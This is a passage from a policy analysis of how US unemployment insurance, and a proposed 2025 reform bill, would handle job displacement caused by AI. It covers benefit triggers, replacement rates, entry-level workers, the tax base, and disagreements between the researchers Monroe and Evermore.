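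Long unemployment can also reduce a person's weekly benefit. A claim normally lasts one year, after which the state sets a new benefit based on more recent wages. Someone who earned $1,000 a week before the layoff but has since done only a few small jobs could requalify for a much lower amount. Evermore writes that this comes up in most prolonged recessions, and that Congress fixed it in December 2020 by letting people stay on their original benefit. The 2025 bill includes a permanent rule on this for people on Extended Benefits.

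The optional trigger would eventually fail too, because of its look-back test. If the unemployment rate jumped to 15 percent and stayed there, a state would stop passing the test in the third year. The test's designers assumed that a high rate that has stopped rising is normal for the state. That assumption is wrong if AI has permanently reduced demand for labor.

#### Higher-paid workers

The pandemic hit restaurants, hotels and shops hardest, so many of the people laid off had low wages. AI may affect more office workers. An analyst in California who earned $2,500 a week would get the state's maximum of $450, or 18 percent of her old pay. With the $600 supplement she would have received 42 percent. If the bill raised the state's maximum to about $1,170, she would get 47 percent.

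The caps limit the cost to the trust fund. In California, the analyst would receive no more per week than someone who had earned about $900 a week. But the caps also make benefits less effective at supporting spending. She would lose $2,050 a week in income under current rules, and if thousands of people in the same city were in her position, local businesses would soon lose sales. In states with high maximums, such as Washington, such a layoff would cost more than the stress test assumes, because the average benefit would be well above $475.

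#### People who were never hired

In 2020, employers mostly cut jobs that people already held. If AI reduces entry-level hiring, the losses will fall partly on people with no earnings record, who can't qualify for regular benefits no matter how much the weekly amount rises. NELP says most jobless workers are ineligible under the current system. A fall in entry-level hiring would increase their share. Monroe writes that there is no conclusive research yet on how AI is affecting entry-level employment, but that people who can't get started in a weak job market tend to earn less for years.

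Only the Jobseeker Allowance would reach graduates looking for a first job. It would help them pay rent while they search, but it would do nothing about the lack of entry-level jobs.

#### Losses that the triggers miss

The triggers use state or national unemployment rates, so mass layoffs in one occupation may not activate them. Suppose an occupation employs three million people and half of them lose their jobs over a year. National unemployment would rise by about 0.9 points, to 4.9 percent. Under current law, that increase would not activate any trigger in most states. Under the 2025 bill, the rapid-rise trigger would add 13 weeks of benefits, then switch off about five months after the layoffs ended because unemployment would no longer be rising.

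A state trigger would work better if the job losses were concentrated in one state. But 13 or 26 extra weeks would then go to everyone on benefits in that state, including people with good job prospects, while workers who lost the same kind of job elsewhere would get none. Basing longer support on a worker's chance of returning to the same occupation would avoid this, although states would need better forecasts than many have now.

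#### A shrinking tax base

In the first year or two, job losses would reduce payroll tax revenue by far less than they would raise benefit costs. Losing 5.2 million jobs would reduce the number of workers by about 3 percent and state revenue by perhaps $1.6 billion, while adding $51 billion in benefits. Losing 19 million jobs would cut revenue by about $6 billion.

The tax base becomes a larger problem if the losses last, since fewer workers would be supporting more claimants. In the three-point case, the bill's added benefits would cost about $115 billion a year, including the $19 billion increase for people already unemployed. Spread over the 145 million remaining workers, that is nearly $800 each, or a little over 1 percent of average pay. A tax of that size would make workers slightly more expensive relative to software. It would probably change few decisions on its own, but it would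 add to employers' incentive to replace workers.

Taxing AI would at least partly avoid that problem. The token tax proposed in the House would start at 2 and 3 percent when unemployment is 5 percent or less and rise with unemployment, according to Fortune. Wyden's white paper describes the data center tax as a consistent source of revenue (Senate Finance Committee (2026)). If layoffs happened because AI worked well and companies bought much more of it, receipts from either tax should grow as payrolls shrank. Neither tax would help as much in an ordinary recession, when companies might cut back on AI too.

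#### Less help from other programs

People without unemployment benefits have less to fall back on than they did in 2020. The budget law of July 2025 made deep cuts to food assistance and to Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, according to Equitable Growth, the research group that published Monroe's paper. Monroe cites research on the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009, when many people used up their benefits before finding work, even after Congress extended them. Their income and spending then fell steeply unless they could move to another program.

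AI layoffs will probably come more slowly and with more warning than the layoffs of 2020, when governors closed businesses within days and agencies had no time to hire or test anything. The warning will help only if states have the money to act on it.

### Whether unemployment insurance is enough

Monroe argues that unemployment insurance would fall short even if Congress improved it. Its designers built it for individual layoffs and ordinary recessions, not for a lasting change in the kinds of work employers need. It can't retrain people or create jobs, and it does nothing for a town that has lost its main employer. Monroe still supports longer benefits, higher replacement rates and easier eligibility, but expects that widespread displacement would also require other policies.

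The third case in the stress test supports this view. With 19 million more people out of work and too few openings, even 78 weeks of benefits would only postpone the loss of income. The program also requires recipients to look for work, which makes sense while there are jobs to find. Changing triggers or formulas would not be enough if AI could do nearly everything employers pay for, because the government would need to support people on some basis other than their search for work.

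Evermore instead compares adding new programs to the current system to "building a house on a broken foundation." Her main evidence is PUA, for which the Labor Department repeatedly revised its instructions. In the fall of 2020, for example, it told states to get a pandemic-related reason from claimants for each week of unemployment, when several states had asked only once. Those states had to go back to everyone who had received PUA that year, and people who didn't reply could end up owing money, even if they never got the notice.

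She also doubts that large training programs are the answer. She would rather rebuild the Employment Service, a federal-state program that matches job seekers with vacancies and once worked closely with unemployment insurance. Monroe also thinks policymakers could restore that link. The two disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both want Congress to repair unemployment insurance and neither thinks weekly checks are enough. Job matching is cheap compared with a year of training, but it depends on employers having vacancies, so it would help more in the first two cases than in the third.

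#### The fastest way to pay people

Supporters can also reply that unemployment insurance is the fastest existing way to get money to people who have lost their jobs. States already hold workers' wage records, can contact their employers and can pay benefits every week. Any new program would have to build or borrow these systems, and Transition Wages would probably depend on the same agencies.

The pandemic gives only partial support for this claim. The Internal Revenue Service did pay people faster than unemployment agencies, depositing one-time stimulus payments for tens of millions of people within about three weeks of the CARES Act. But many of those people were still employed, and the IRS could pay them quickly because it already had their bank details and didn't need to know whether they had lost a job. Unemployment agencies had to establish that, and many claims stalled at that step.

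So unemployment insurance is the fastest way to pay the unemployed specifically, but only those who have wage records and whose claims need no investigation. In a sudden collapse like the third case, Congress could use the tax system to send everyone a flat payment for the first month or two, which would give agencies time to process claims. That would waste a lot of money on people who didn't need it, but a backlog of four million claims would be worse. In the slower cases, Congress would have no reason to pay everyone, and repairing the existing system looks like much better value.

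#### Preparing without knowing the scale

Nobody knows which of the three cases, if any, will happen. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), also from Equitable Growth, argues that this uncertainty is no reason to delay. Evermore agrees that policymakers don't need to know the scale of AI displacement before they act.

This argument is strongest for measures that would help in any recession, such as better triggers, working claims systems and larger reserves. These would be useful even if AI eliminates few jobs, and most of the extra weeks of benefits would cost nothing until unemployment rises. The argument is weaker for parts of the bill that cost money every year, such as the higher weekly benefits. Those would cost about $19 billion a year at today's unemployment rate, so Congress would have to justify them by how they help people who lose their jobs now.
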